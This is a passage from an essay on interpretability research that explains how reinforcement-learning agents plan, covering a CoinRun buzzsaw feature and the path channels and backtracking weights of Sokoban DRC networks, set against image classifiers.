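Hilton and colleagues also edited the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw in 12.76% of them, up from 0.37% before the edit, while its other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature guides the agent's actions, though it isn't the only thing that does, because the failure rate reached 32.20% when the buzzsaws were invisible.

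None of this shows how the objects' effects combine, because integrated gradients, like the estimates behind the activation atlases, can make an AND look like a sum. If both inputs are 1, integrated gradients assigns each a credit of 0.5, whether the function is the AND, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), or the sum, 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*.

The answer must lie in the later layers, but the analysis makes little progress there. Hilton and colleagues gave the network extra fully connected layers to allow more non-visual processing, but they found its high-level features hard to decipher, describing them as mixtures of combinations of objects. Optimised images did not help, because beyond the first layer they were featureless clouds of colour.

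One possible reason is that the game varies too little. Hilton and colleagues suggest that features become interpretable at a given level of abstraction only if the training examples vary enough at that level. CoinRun rearranges its objects in every level but keeps the same few rules. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, against 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, and Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, late features that nobody can interpret may still follow rules.

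### A plan as a map of arrows

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two teams have studied DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) networks, which have convolutional layers with memory. Both teams concentrated on a version that runs through its three layers three times before every move. Training rewarded it for solving levels, but it has no built-in search procedure or model of the rules.

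However, the researchers gave these networks the objects directly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the network's input is an image of a board on which each box is a single brown pixel and each target a single red one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the input includes a code for what is on each square. These networks therefore start roughly where a classifier's late layers do, and almost all of their computation happens after the objects have been identified.

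Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if at all, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square but did far better than a probe trained on the board itself. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. They also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better on the activations than on the board, so a map of arrows describes what the network stores better than a list of moves does.

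Taufeeque and colleagues found that the arrows can be read without a probe. One channel, for example, is active at the squares from which a box will move right. They counted 59 such path channels among the 96 in the three layers. To check the labels, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6% for the path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

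### Extending and revising the plan

The first weights in the network place short pieces of path next to boxes and targets. Others then extend these pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. A simplified formula for one row of squares, which leaves out the gates that limit the activations, is

$$r'(x)=r(x)+w\,r(x-1)+w\,r(x+1)-c\,d(x)-k\,o(x)$$

where *r*(*x*) is the strength of the plan to push a box right from square *x*, *d*(*x*) is the strength of the plan to push it down from the same square, and *o*(*x*) is 1 if the square is a wall. The first term with *w* extends a path forwards and the second extends it backwards. Further weights turn a path round a corner. They are smaller than those for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.

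The same weights let the network backtrack. Suppose *w* is 0.5, squares 1 to 3 each have a strength of 1, and square 4 is a wall with a strength of −4. One round later, square 3 has a strength of 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 and drops out of the plan. The negative value spreads back along the path until it reaches a square with an alternative, and that alternative can then take over. Where two directions compete at one square, they inhibit each other through weights like *c*, and the stronger one wins.

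Taufeeque and colleagues tested these mechanisms separately. Where a negative value at an obstacle seemed about to weaken a neighbouring square, they made the value positive. This kept the neighbour in the plan 85.1% of the time in channels for moves far ahead and 48.9% of the time in channels for the next few moves. When they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" inhibit each other, two rival routes both stayed active. Multiplying the weights that update the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 squares wide, whereas it had failed on those wider than 15.

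The network usually takes the shortest route because short routes connect first, and it seems not to represent length at all. In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started it off with two partly drawn routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. An observer who saw only its usual choices might conclude that it compares lengths.

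Bush and colleagues changed the agent's whole plan by adding directions from a probe. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of a longer route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. The baseline used directions from untrained probes.

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
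|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence of reasoning than a formula fitted to a unit's responses, because the researchers inserted a different intermediate conclusion and the network acted on it for the rest of the level. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar channels and weights in four more networks they trained separately. Their account is still incomplete, since they left 21 channels unlabeled and can't explain when the network switches from one box to another.

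In a forum discussion of *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, a commenter suggested that networks for tasks other than image classification are probably harder to understand. The post's author disagreed, and thought planning was much more likely than image recognition to involve "crisp mathematisable algorithms". The Sokoban work fits this view, since a few kinds of weights explain most of the planning. But Sokoban takes place on a grid with ready-made objects, which is about as crisp as a task can be, and hand-built curve detectors show that parts of image recognition have compact descriptions too.

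### What recurrence adds

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself and applies the same weights again. In Sokoban, a 3×3 kernel can extend a plan by only one square per pass, so a long route takes many passes. A recurrent network can learn once how to extend a path, then reuse that rule as often as necessary. InceptionV1 runs each of its modules once, with separate weights, so it would have to learn the rule again in every module.

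The agent's plan also became more accurate over 15 additional passes when Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before its first move. Running a classifier like InceptionV1 again on the same photograph doesn't help, because it gives the same scores. InceptionV1 also can't revise an intermediate result. If mixed5b detects a contradiction, no connection carries that information back to mixed4c.

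Recurrence may not be essential, however. Bush and colleagues also trained a 24-block ResNet without recurrence to play Sokoban. Probes for the boxes' routes improved up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's own route up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first planned the pushes and then planned how to get into position. In two of four example levels, the plan was complete by the tenth block. These preliminary results suggest that a deep enough feedforward network can spread planning over its layers. Inception modules may be less suited to this because, unlike residual blocks, they don't add their output to their input.

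### The same signs in image classifiers

The weights that extend a plan have a strict spatial layout, much like those that join short arcs into a curve. A lack of spatial layout in the weights is therefore an unreliable sign of inference, and the car detector's preference for windows above wheels is weaker evidence against inference than it first appeared.

Other signs are more useful, and researchers have looked for some of them in classifiers:

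| Sign | Sokoban networks | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations stand for something not visible in the image | Future moves | Bozoukov's link from animal faces to legs, possibly a side effect of his method |
| Rival conclusions suppress each other | Removing the inhibition leaves both routes active | Left- and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, but Olah reported removing a detector, not the inhibition alone |
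| Later processing revises earlier conclusions | Backtracking from walls | Late blocks of residual networks correct borderline cases, according to Jastrzębski and colleagues |
| Writing in a conclusion changes what follows | Agents take the longer route | Bau and colleagues and Sharma removed features instead |

An experiment based on the last row could add the direction for "snow" to a late layer while a scene classifier processes a photograph of a kitchen, then record which units above that layer respond. If the network only adds up evidence, the ski-resort score should rise by about the same amount in any photograph, but if it follows a rule, the effect should depend on whether the photograph also shows mountains or chairlifts.

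Researchers have not found such rules in classifiers so far, but this is only weak evidence that the rules are absent. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that earlier work labelled the features of vision networks very thoroughly but explained only a small part of InceptionV1 at the level of weights. The most detailed explanation is of the curve circuit, which lies below the late layers.
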